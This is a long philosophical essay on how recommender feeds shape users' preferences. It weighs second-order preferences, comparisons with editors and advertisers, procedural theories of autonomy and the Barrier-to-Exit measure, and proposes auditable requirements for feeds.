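Suppose a teenage boy loves musicals but wishes he didn't, because his friends laugh at him. Musicals are a guilty pleasure for him, and a system that acted on his wish would help him stop loving them. But he may also wish he weren't so embarrassed, which is a third-order preference, and he might be better off losing the embarrassment than the pleasure. The fourfold table can identify the conflict between his love of musicals and his wish to be rid of it, but not which of the two should change.

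If a taste needs support from a second-order preference, that preference may seem to need support from a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that once someone identifies decisively with a desire, no question remains about higher orders. In practice, few people have fourth-order preferences about videos, so a company would soon run out of questions to ask. That would end the regress, but it would not show that the boy's last answer should overrule the others.

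People may also state ideals they don't hold. The gossip viewer might ask for science because it sounds better than gossip. The system can't tell from her viewing whether she means it, because sincere people also fail to act on their wishes, as the unwilling addict does. It could learn more by showing her sample feeds with different values of k, so that she could see what she would be giving up, and by letting her request lapse after a month unless she renewed it. If she watched a month of science clips and then asked for another, she probably meant it, although the month itself may have strengthened the wish.

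### Selves that nobody can foresee

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they cannot assess beforehand. Such an experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about. Having a first child is Paul's best-known example. People who consent to such a change, perhaps including the would-be poet, do so without knowing what it will be like to be the person who results.

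Learning to enjoy science clips is rarely so drastic, and a user can try a few and stop. A year of videos that draws someone into a religion or a political movement could be much more like Paul's cases. Transformative experiences can also change second-order preferences. Ashton and Franklin give chronic illness as an example. A goal that someone set before falling ill may no longer suit them.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. A feed could similarly let users ask for unfamiliar videos without naming a taste they want to end up with. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) tests a switch that fills up to two-thirds of a film list with kinds the user has watched less. A language model standing in for users chose the more varied lists 72.7% of the time in one setup but only 37.7% in another. With the switch on or off, the lists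 almost never included films that the real users had rated highly, so this version doesn't yet show that people would enjoy exploring this way.

### Is greater stability enough?

Defenders of the proposal can reply that second-order preferences need only be more stable than tastes. Ashton and Franklin claim they are. In their example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now, but not their wish to be healthy. Suppose a feed shifts people's tastes by 5 points a month and their wishes by half a point. After a year, their tastes have moved 60 points and their wishes 6, so their original wishes are still a fairly good guide. The system would also gain less from trying to change wishes, although over a long enough horizon even slow changes can benefit it.

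There is little evidence for this stability. Ashton and Franklin cite Richard Pettigrew's philosophical work on changing selves but no measurements, and they say nobody knows how easily a recommender could change second-order preferences. Their example also compares a passing appetite with a long-standing aim. It would be fairer to compare the gossip viewer's settled taste for gossip with a wish to like science that she formed last Sunday. In that case, the taste may well be more stable.

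Researchers could test the claim by running the two-month experiment on considered judgments and also asking people which tastes they would like to have. If the feeds changed people's judgments of the videos much more than they changed these wishes, the wishes would be a steadier basis for a target. But a steady wish could still be bad for the person who holds it. The boy's embarrassment about musicals, for example, might easily outlast his love of them.

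## Whether recommenders differ from editors, teachers and advertisers

The boy who wishes he didn't love musicals got that wish from his friends, without any help from a recommender. People have always picked up tastes this way, and also from editors, librarians and teachers, whose work includes deciding what others will read. Perhaps, then, recommenders do nothing new. This *deflationary argument* runs as follows:

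1. Anyone who selects what other people see shapes their preferences.
2. When editors, librarians, teachers and friends do this, it is usually acceptable.
3. Recommenders do the same thing.
4. So their influence on preferences raises no special problem.

The word "recommender", with its suggestion of friendly advice, helps make premise 3 sound obvious.

### No feed without influence

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) observes that people choose books, neighborhoods and even careers partly because somebody recommended them, and that these recommendations help make people who they are. Someone who had never taken a recommendation would probably have hardly any tastes in books, rather than purer ones.

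The argument is strongest when its defenders add that even the simplest feeds shape tastes. A chronological feed makes an account's visibility proportional to how much it posts, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains. Suppose a woman follows only a news outlet that posts 40 times a day and her sister, who posts once. Her sister's posts then make up about 2% of her feed, however much the woman would like to hear from her. Ranking by popularity instead tends to keep early favorites on top regardless of their quality, according to *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026).

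*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes an experiment in which Twitter users spent two weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline. News made up 3.26% of the tweets in the chronological timeline and 0.94% in the algorithmic one. The chronological timeline also showed news from more extreme sources and more news that matched users' politics. Even a random feed shows more of whatever is most common in the catalogue, so a company that turns off its ranking algorithm replaces one influence on users with another.

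Many researchers who worry about recommenders accept this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) rejects the idea that any significant change in preference is manipulation, and Ashton and Franklin think it would be a mistake to stop recommenders from ever changing preferences, because users often consent to the change. Premise 1 is safe, so the argument depends on the other two.

### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

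Economists had a similar dispute about advertising before recommenders existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that a rich country should keep producing more because its people want more. He imagined a man whom demons give a passion for silk shirts one morning and chamber pots the next. It would make sense to help him find these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

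Galbraith thought rich societies were like the second man. Production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbors have bought, and actively, through advertising. He called this the *dependence effect* and concluded: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." More production might then leave people no better off, since it would add wants as well as goods. He objected to crediting a process for satisfying wants it had created, not to wants merely because they had odd or frivolous origins.

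In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) replied to Galbraith that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, so books create the desire they satisfy, and schools deliberately give children a taste for them. Hayek argued that if Galbraith were right, literature would have little value, which is absurd.

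A want can be important even if the thing that satisfies it also created it. For example, a love of Jane Austen's novels can matter a great deal to someone who would never have missed them if she hadn't written them. An objection to recommenders therefore fails if it rests only on their having created a taste.

But Hayek's example doesn't show that satisfying a created want is enough to justify creating it. Suppose one school teaches Austen and another teaches Trollope, and the pupils of each come to love the author they studied. Their enjoyment can't show which school chose better. Schools usually defend teaching poetry on the grounds that it teaches pupils to read closely or is worth knowing, rather than that some pupils end up liking it. Galbraith's claim about what can justify production therefore survives in a weaker form. Production that creates wants needs a justification beyond the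 fact that it then satisfies them.

Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what consumers want, because each competes with many other producers and with the example of friends and neighbors. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could do this deliberately. His argument applies better to people who make videos than to the platform, which ranks all their videos with one system. The platform may even decide which friends' examples a user sees. But users also have other apps and lives outside them, and the modest effects in most experiments suggest that no feed comes close to determining what people want.

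### Six possible differences

Premise 3 would be false if recommenders had some important feature that human curators lack. There are at least six candidates, but for each one, some human curators have it and some recommenders don't.

| Possible difference | A human curator who shares it | A recommender that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | A private tutor | A list of the most shared posts, the same for everyone |
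| Optimization against the user's own responses | A tabloid editor who repeats whatever sold best | A feed ranked by values the user selects |
| Opacity | A friend who says "you'd love this" and won't say why | A chronological feed |
| Scale | The officials who set a national curriculum | A small library's suggestion tool |
| No accountable editor | A group of friends with no leader | A newspaper's recommender that a named editor supervises |
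| Difficulty of leaving | A teacher in a compulsory school | A film site whose users can easily quit or start again |

California restricts minors' access to personalized feeds unless a parent consents, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court rejected most of a technology trade group's challenge to the restrictions, in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025). But tutors personalize too, and parents pay them for it. Personalization does, however, remove a common object of criticism. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page and can complain about it together, but the user of a personalized feed doesn't know what other people see. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar make a related point about advertising in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), a paper about software that targets people using their data. Someone might resist an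 advertisement if she knew that the company was selling the same product to other people with a conflicting message.

American courts have considered *optimization against the user's own responses*. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's own standards as a form of expression. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) takes this to mean that platforms have the same broad power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages. But the Court left open whether this covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", and Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that judges have since cited this exception in cases against Meta and TikTok. The courts were deciding what the government may regulate, not whether a feed is good for its users. Even so, the exception points to a real difference between such algorithms and editors, who can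 think a story deserves the front page even if few people will read it.

Few large feeds respond solely to behavior. A simplified scoring formula that Brown quotes adds points for likely comments and shares but subtracts points for likely clickbait and low-quality news. At the other extreme, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests feeds that rank posts by how strongly they express values the user has selected, with a language model scoring each post. The resulting order did not correlate with the order in users' engagement-based feeds.

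Of the six differences, this one bears most directly on whether preferences can serve as a target, because a system scored on users' responses can raise its score by changing how they respond. The tabloid editor has a similar incentive, but he gets one sales figure a day for all his readers, while a feed collects responses from each user separately, many times an hour.

*Opacity* can mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who lives in Whitechapel, a London neighborhood with a large Muslim population. Her feed shows her many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she behaves like one, so she sees less of her conservative relatives. But the posts may have appeared only because of where she lives. If a friend had recommended them, she could have asked why. Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves, and cites a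 BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting. He objects that users can't tell which of these inferences to trust.

A small bias has a larger effect when it reaches more people. A librarian who slightly prefers crime novels influences only the readers in one town. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that recommenders have cumulative effects on whole cultures, even though each recommendation addresses one person. A national curriculum also has cumulative effects, but voters can replace the government that sets it.

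Feeds have *no accountable editor* for individual recommendations, though people do set the ranking rules, as when somebody at X decided how much more a reply should count than a like. Nobody decided that the gossip viewer should see another gossip clip at eleven at night, so she has no one to ask about it. The boy's friends have no editor either, but he can argue with them.

Users can delete an app more easily than pupils can leave school, but a recommender can still make it hard for users to change their preferences. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, calls this difficulty *Barrier-to-Exit*. For example, a user who wants to give up gossip may have to skip clips about it for weeks before the feed stops offering them.

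None of the six differences separates every recommender from every human curator. That isn't enough to support premise 3, because large commercial feeds combine all six to some degree, and the combination matters. Compulsory schooling is acceptable partly because teachers are accountable and parents can find out what they teach. If a school hid its lessons, gave each child different ones and chose them by what kept that child in the building longest, few people would defend it by saying that all teachers influence children. The comparison with human curators therefore shows neither that a large feed's influence is acceptable nor that it is harmful.

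### Benn and Lazar on the system as a whole

Benn and Lazar agree with much of the deflationary argument where individuals are concerned. They define *automated influence* as using AI to collect and analyze people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behavior, which covers both recommenders and targeted advertising. They think manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to choose something much worse than they otherwise would have. By that measure, most users have only a weak complaint. Targeted advertising seldom persuades any particular person, advertisers exploited people's biases long before they had AI, and an addictive feed is presumably not much more manipulative than an addictive video game.

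In their view, the serious objections are *structural*, meaning they concern the distribution of power and the combined effects of many small influences. One such objection is to *stochastic manipulation*, in which each attempt will probably fail but the attempts together change what a group does. Suppose a feed reaches 10 million voters and persuades 1 in 200 to switch from one party to the other. That is 50,000 people, enough to turn a defeat by 49.6% to 50.4% into a victory. All 10 million voters can object that one company was able to decide the election, including the 199 in every 200 whose votes the feed didn't change.

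Consent doesn't remove this objection. Benn and Lazar point out that a company can train a predictive model on data from perhaps a fifth of its users, then infer facts about the rest from the little that everyone has to reveal. Someone who refuses to share more gains almost no protection, so her real choice is whether to use such services at all. They conclude that societies have to decide together how to govern this power, and that it currently lacks legitimacy. They admit they have no attractive solution, because fixing the problems would take a central authority, and they distrust both technology companies and governments in that role.

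The X experiment gives Benn and Lazar's argument some support, since the small average shifts in opinion it found matter mainly when added up across many people. But party support did not measurably change, so any effect of such shifts on election results is still speculative. Benn and Lazar also write that recommenders drive people toward extreme content, with more confidence than the later evidence allows. The experiment with bots on YouTube found no such push on average. Still, a company could have too much power over what people see even if it had so far used that power harmlessly.

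The structural objection applies to a newspaper owner with a near monopoly as well as to recommenders. It counts against premise 2 as much as premise 3. People who accept editors' influence usually assume that there are several editors and that they disagree.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its exercise is rightful. By this definition, a system can improve people's lives and still lack legitimacy. The definition has a drawback when applied to a feed, because a feed that influences people's opinions might also influence their opinions about who should run it.

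### Acceptable influence and a usable target

Even if the deflationary argument succeeds and a feed's influence is no worse than a good teacher's, it doesn't follow that the company can safely use its users' preferences as the target.

Suppose a school assigns pupils at random to a chess club or a choir. Both teachers are patient and honest, and no parent objects. By summer, each group wants more of the activity it was assigned. Neither teacher has done anything wrong, but if the head teacher holds a vote on which club to expand, the result will depend on how many pupils she put in each, as it did with feeds A and B.

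Using preferences as the target can also change how the teachers behave. If the school paid the choir teacher based on her pupils' ratings of the choir, she could earn more by dropping the difficult pieces or by telling the singers that chess is for boring people. Her influence was easy to accept partly because she wasn't paid this way. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a settled theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI systems can learn to do so too. But a recommender whose target is the sum of its users' responses is in the same position as a teacher paid by ratings.

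The reverse inference also fails. The head teacher's vote is useless whether or not the teachers behaved well, so its failure is not evidence that either teacher behaved badly. Likewise, a company could find that it can't use its users' preferences to decide which feed to keep, even though neither feed had influenced anyone in an objectionable way.

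## Judging how a preference was formed

Nobody objected to how the chess and choir teachers influenced their pupils, whichever club the pupils came to prefer. A company could similarly judge its feed by whether users' preferences formed in a way that leaves them the users' own, rather than by whether the feed satisfies those preferences. This test is based on *procedural autonomy*, the idea that a preference is a person's own if it formed in the right way, whatever its content.

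Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) uses an example to show why a preference's history might matter. A man offers a guest an ornament because he always wants other people to have what they want. He has this preference because his family punished him whenever he wanted something for himself. His offer is sincere, he endorses his generosity on reflection, and there is nothing wrong with generosity. Yet it seems wrong to take the ornament. If the problem is neither his sincerity nor the preference itself, it must be how he came to have the preference. But almost every preference has outside influences, so a theory has to identify which influences are bad.

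### A taste for true crime

Suppose a man with no interest in true crime joins a video app. Over six months, the app tests thousands of true crime recommendations on him, varying the case, opening seconds, thumbnail, length and time of day, and repeats whatever keeps him watching. By the end, he loves true crime. He follows trials, reads about forensics and looks forward to new videos. The app never told him about the tests, and nobody at the company decided that he should like the genre.

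One way to decide whether this taste is his own is to ask whether he stands by it. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) argued that people are autonomous when they reflect on what motivates them and identify with it, provided that the identification meets certain procedural constraints. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) divides this theory into two conditions. *Authenticity* requires a person to identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. *Procedural independence* requires that no influence has made this process of identification "in some way alien to the individual".

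The true-crime fan meets the first condition if he thinks about his taste and is glad to have it. The second condition concerns his reflection more than his taste. A feed could make him love true crime and still leave him able to think clearly about whether that is good. He would be more likely to fail the second condition if the feed also showed him a stream of videos praising true-crime fans as unusually perceptive, because those videos would influence the judgment he uses to approve of his taste.

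Dworkin's examples of influences that subvert reflection include hypnotic suggestion and subliminal messages. But Colburn (2015) points out in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that Dworkin concedes he has no general criterion for telling such influences from harmless ones, so it is unclear whether running thousands of tests on someone counts as one.

John Christman looks at how the desire itself developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

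1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To apply Christman's test, the app could show the fan its records. Perhaps it tried forty openings on him in February and found that he watched longest when a video began with a missing child. One user might not mind this, while another would have deleted the app had he known. The taste would be autonomous in the first user but not in the second, even though the app treated them identically, so a company can't apply the test just by inspecting its software.

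The timing of the man's attitude also matters. In January he might have resisted becoming a true-crime fan, but by summer he may be grateful for it. Christman's original conditions concern his attitude while the taste was developing. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Christman later required instead that a person would not feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on it and on how it arose. A company could ask the fan about this today, but the feed has already changed the person who would be answering.

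Weimer raises a similar problem by imagining two people with identical minds, one shaped by ordinary life and the other by brainwashers. How they react to learning their histories depends on the minds they have now. If both are relaxed about brainwashing, the brainwashed person could pass Christman's later test.

### Bypassed judgment and hidden causes

Alfred Mele's theory relies less on the person's own verdict. As Weimer explains, Mele considers an attitude *compelled* if it came about in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for controlling their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their values, and the person is "practically unable to shed" it as a result. Mele makes two exceptions. The attitude is not compelled if the person arranged the bypassing. It is also not compelled if they have, or once had, other attitudes that would support it, unless those attitudes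 are themselves unshakable products of bypassing the person didn't arrange.

An app that finds the video openings most likely to hold a viewer's attention before he has decided whether to watch arguably bypasses some of his judgment. But the fan could probably lose his taste for true crime by spending a few months away from the app, in which case the taste doesn't meet Mele's conditions for compulsion. If he was always curious about how courts work, the second exception might also apply. Few tastes in videos would count as compelled by this standard, although some compulsive viewing might.

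Weimer argues that acquiring a desire freely isn't enough to make it autonomous, because people can later lose control of it. In Mele's example, an addiction specialist called Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides to stop but can't. Weimer adds Beth, who could quit if she decided to, but whose addiction prevents her from thinking rationally about whether she should. Neither holds her desire autonomously. Martin Luther, by contrast, could have held his convictions autonomously even if he was unable to give them up, as long as he could have reconsidered them in response to important new evidence.

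Suppose the fan becomes afraid to walk home at night. If he can connect the fear to his viewing and cut down, he still has the control that Weimer thinks autonomy requires. If the next video always begins before he can think about it, he is a little like Beth. A company would therefore have to consider how its feed affects users now as well as how it first attracted them to a genre.

Colburn explains the case of the fox and the grapes as covert influence, and he turns that idea into a general test. A preference fails if its explanation would no longer hold once the person knew about it. The philosopher Roger Crisp gives the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, which makes people in the audience want some. Once they learn about the flashes, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may reject the desire as an unwelcome craving. In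 either case, the flashes alone no longer explain a sincere preference.

An influence can be secret without being covert in this sense. The app's tests are secret, but a gripping opening usually grips even people who know the app chose it from forty, so most of the fan's taste would pass. Some thumbnails might fail if they work only because he doesn't notice which of his anxieties they exploit. Colburn discusses Crisp's similar example of an imaginary cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, whose advertising appeals to an unconscious desire for adventure. The advertisements would look ridiculous if they openly told adventurous people to buy the makeup.

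In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Someone could learn about the flashes and keep the preference. Bruckner thinks people should reflect on both what they prefer and how they came to prefer it. This again relies on the person's own verdict, which the feed may have influenced.

According to Ashton and Franklin, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about online manipulation in 2018, count an influence as manipulation only if it is hidden. Ashton and Franklin themselves agree with Benn and Lazar that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. Telling the fan about the tests would therefore clear the company of manipulation on the first view but not on the second. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that manipulation might mean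 an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences. The fan's case is harder to classify under that definition, because the company chose to run the tests but did not choose the taste they produced.

### Making up one's own mind

Pettigrew proposes judging a preference by the mechanism that produced it. In one of his examples, Holt has never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull and repetitive, as a way to form a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. The pressure was unjust, but Holt formed the new preference by paying attention to parenthood itself, and so was free to make up their own mind.

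The man who gave away the ornament had much less freedom, because wanting things for himself brought punishment. Pettigrew also describes a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery after growing up in a society where everyone teaches that only a productive life has value. The patient may be free to think about that view but lacks the resources to do so well, such as access to other ways of thinking.

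Pettigrew discusses unjust social pressure, but the same distinction helps with feeds. If the fan came to love true crime by noticing how detectives test a theory, his taste resembles Holt's love of parenting. If the feed convinced him that murderers are everywhere and that watching will keep him safe, he is more like the patient. We can't tell which he is from how long he watches, because a cliffhanger can hold someone's attention without making him think about anything. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has examined a related question, which she calls *legitimate value change*, emphasizing whether people can determine for themselves how their values change.

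Knowing how preferences were formed could also help to distinguish Bob from Diana, whose preferences Carroll and colleagues represent with the same numbers. A designer who knew that Bob had seen only one side of the evidence, and that Diana had found out for herself what a workout was like, would have a reason to treat them differently.

### Four requirements for a feed

Dworkin, Christman, Mele and Colburn were not writing rules for recommenders, but their theories suggest some requirements that an auditor could check.

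| Requirement | Why it matters | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed aims | People can't judge how a taste formed if they don't know what the system was trying to achieve | Read the published target, and confirm that users can see what the system has tested on them |
| Real alternatives | Someone who sees only one kind of video has little to compare it with | Measure how often users see good videos outside their main interests |
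| Working controls | People need to be able to act when they reconsider a taste | Ask a test account's feed for no true crime, then count the true-crime videos among the next 100 |
| Easy exit | A user who is changing shouldn't have to fight the system's old picture of them | Change a test account's behavior and measure how long the feed takes to follow |

Most of these checks have an important advantage over clicks and ratings because they don't depend on what users have come to like. If the button for removing true crime does nothing, the company can't pass the third check by making the fan happier with true crime.

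They can also detect misconduct that influences no one. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish being an autonomous agent from having a right to be treated as one. A website that tries to mislead its visitors may violate that right even if experienced users see through the trick and their autonomy is never at risk.

### Measuring the difficulty of changing

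Barrier-to-Exit is an attempt to quantify the last requirement. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced it in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* as a proxy for the effort a user must make before a system recognizes that their preferences have changed. They were partly concerned with people going through major changes of identity, such as a gender transition or a new career. Such people cannot undo having watched a film, so old records may keep shaping what they see.

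The measure starts with a score for a user's interest in a category during each period:

interest = relevance₁ × rating₁ + relevance₂ × rating₂ + …

Each term is for one film or book the user rated, and relevance is how well that film or book fits the category. The user's normal range runs from two standard deviations below the average of their recent scores to two above it. When the user's interest rises above this range and later falls below it, the Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between.

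Suppose a reader's interest in thrillers peaks, then passes through scores of 12, 10 and 8 before dropping below the range. Her barrier is the sum of those scores, 30. Another reader's interest passes through 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, so his barrier is 50. Rakova and Chowdhury would say that a system with lower barriers overall lets people change more readily. They demonstrated the calculation with one user's film ratings from MovieLens and warned that the measure doesn't generalize easily across users.

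*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* applies the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The dataset has about 51 million ratings, but the study includes only people with more than 20 ratings whose interest in some category rose and fell in the required way. That left 84,806 barriers, from about 51,000 readers and 330 categories. After adjusting for how many books each reader rated, the barriers grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years.

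This is weak evidence that Amazon's recommender made it harder for readers to change. The data contain no recommendations, and Amazon probably learns more from what people browse and buy than from how they rate it. A reader who gradually tires of thrillers can have a high barrier even if nothing is stopping her from reading something else. The score also rises if people give more stars. The early years have few observations, so the long-term trend is less certain, and the results come from unusually active reviewers. The study concludes that it has not found a "smoking gun".

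The measure also covers only people whose interest eventually fell. If a recommender kept someone reading thrillers forever, that person would have no Barrier-to-Exit value. The average could even improve if the readers who found it hardest to leave stopped leaving.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* suggests that auditors could also use fake profiles to examine the system directly. The YouTube bot experiment did something similar when it switched far-right viewing histories to moderate videos and tracked how soon the suggestions changed. Fake profiles are a better way to measure how quickly a feed responds, but they can't be used to measure how hard it is for a person to lose a taste.

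### What to put first

A feed that meets all four requirements still has to rank some items above others. Suppose one feed would turn a new user into a true-crime fan and another would turn him into a history fan. Both disclose their aims, offer alternatives, obey his instructions and let him leave. He would stand by either taste if he knew how it had formed. Both feeds meet the requirements, so the requirements give the company no reason to choose one over the other.

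Procedural autonomy therefore works as a *constraint*. It rules out some feeds, and the company still needs a target for choosing among the rest:

best permitted feed = the feed with the highest target score among those that meet the requirements

If the target is watch time, the system may still have an incentive to change its users' preferences in any way the requirements allow. Suppose a covertly manipulative feed would get 100 minutes a day, an acceptable feed that changes users' tastes would get 80, and an acceptable feed that leaves them unchanged would get 70. The requirements exclude the first feed, so the system picks the second. The resulting change in tastes may be harmless.

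Turning the constraint into a target would be risky. If a company scored its feed on the share of users who say they are comfortable with how their tastes formed, for example, the system could raise its score by making people less bothered by manipulation. Auditors can avoid this by checking how the feed behaves and keeping their results out of the score that the system is trained to raise.

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommender systems compromise users' agency, and that language model agents could match people with content while better respecting their privacy and autonomy. An agent that worked for the user and could search many platforms might make it easier to find alternatives and leave any one service. But it would still have to decide what to show first, and its choices would influence the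 user too.

### A servile preference with a good history

Suppose a woman watches videos every day about obeying her husband. She looked for them herself, has seen plenty of other views, understands how the feed works and could remove the videos in seconds. After careful thought, she still wants them. Many people will doubt that she is autonomous, but her preference passes every procedural test. Dworkin accepted this kind of result and thought a person could autonomously choose to live at someone else's command.

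*Substantive* accounts of autonomy avoid it by restricting what an autonomous person can want or value. A defender of the procedural view may reply that most real cases of servility have a bad history. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks the woman may be more autonomous if she acts on the desire she disapproves of. Colburn thinks the problem is her wish to be obedient, which looks like the result of brainwashing.

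This reply doesn't cover the woman whose history was good. It seems better to accept her preference as her own than to let a video platform decide which of its users' wants are too servile to count. Because videos that encourage abuse are harmful, the company can still decline to promote them without claiming that the woman doesn't know her own mind.

On *relational* accounts, autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their psychology. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds. On *causally* relational accounts, relationships and social surroundings help people develop and exercise autonomy, while on *constitutively* relational accounts, autonomy partly consists in having a certain social environment or standing. If the woman has no money of her own and nowhere else to live, she could lack autonomy on a constitutively relational account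 even if she reasons perfectly well.

A feed can do little to change her marriage, but relational accounts also affect what counts as an easy exit. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that recommenders help shape the environment in which people act. If a school announces everything on one app, a parent can delete the app in a second but can't in practice stop using it.

### Shaped reflection and vague limits

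Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, since indoctrination may have produced those desires too. The fan's judgment of his own history has the same problem. After years of personalized feeds, he may think it normal for an app to run thousands of tests on him. Dworkin's procedural independence was supposed to prevent this, but Vice argues that some people who satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions are clearly not autonomous.

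The objection applies less to Mele's and Colburn's conditions, because whether an influence bypassed someone's judgment, or worked only while hidden, doesn't depend on whether that person minds. But somebody else then has to decide what counts as bypassing. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that with theories of this kind, it may be hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between causes that defeat autonomy and ordinary causes. They also warn against an idealized standard, because psychologists have found that context and automatic processes affect even choices that seem rational.

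Simple rules about what caused a preference don't help much in judging whether it is authentic. Colburn considers the rule that authentic preferences have no outside cause, which would exclude his wish to hear more Handel because it arose from hearing Handel. Another rule he considers is that no other person may have caused the preference. This would exclude a love of Handel that began when a friend lent him a CD, but allow a naturally acquired addiction.

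The limits for a feed are vague as well. Most people would accept a newspaper that tries two headlines, and many would be uneasy about an app that tries thousands of variants on one person, but no particular number of tests separates the two cases. Regulators deal with this kind of vagueness when they set speed limits. A rule that a feed must stop showing a topic within 20 videos of a user's request would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could follow it and an auditor could check it. Such a rule can establish only that the feed has left users a reasonable chance to change course, not that their preferences are truly their own.

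### The burden on users

Disclosures and controls may also give users work they don't want. In the Compass trial, people who had to make every adjustment themselves rarely did. Hardly anyone would read a list of thousands of tests. Bonicalzi and colleagues acknowledge that part of a recommender's value is that it saves people from sorting through too many options.

Auditors can take over much of this work, since they can test controls and exits with their own accounts. The company can also provide alternatives by default. Rakova and Chowdhury suggest alerting users when the barrier for a category passes a threshold, and letting them adjust that threshold.

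For most people, an occasional short question might be enough. The app could tell the fan that true crime has grown from 2% of his feed to 60% since January, and ask whether he wants to keep it there, reduce it or try a month of something else. He may well ignore the question. The company then has to decide whether to leave the feed as it is or make it more varied, and either default will affect what he wants next.
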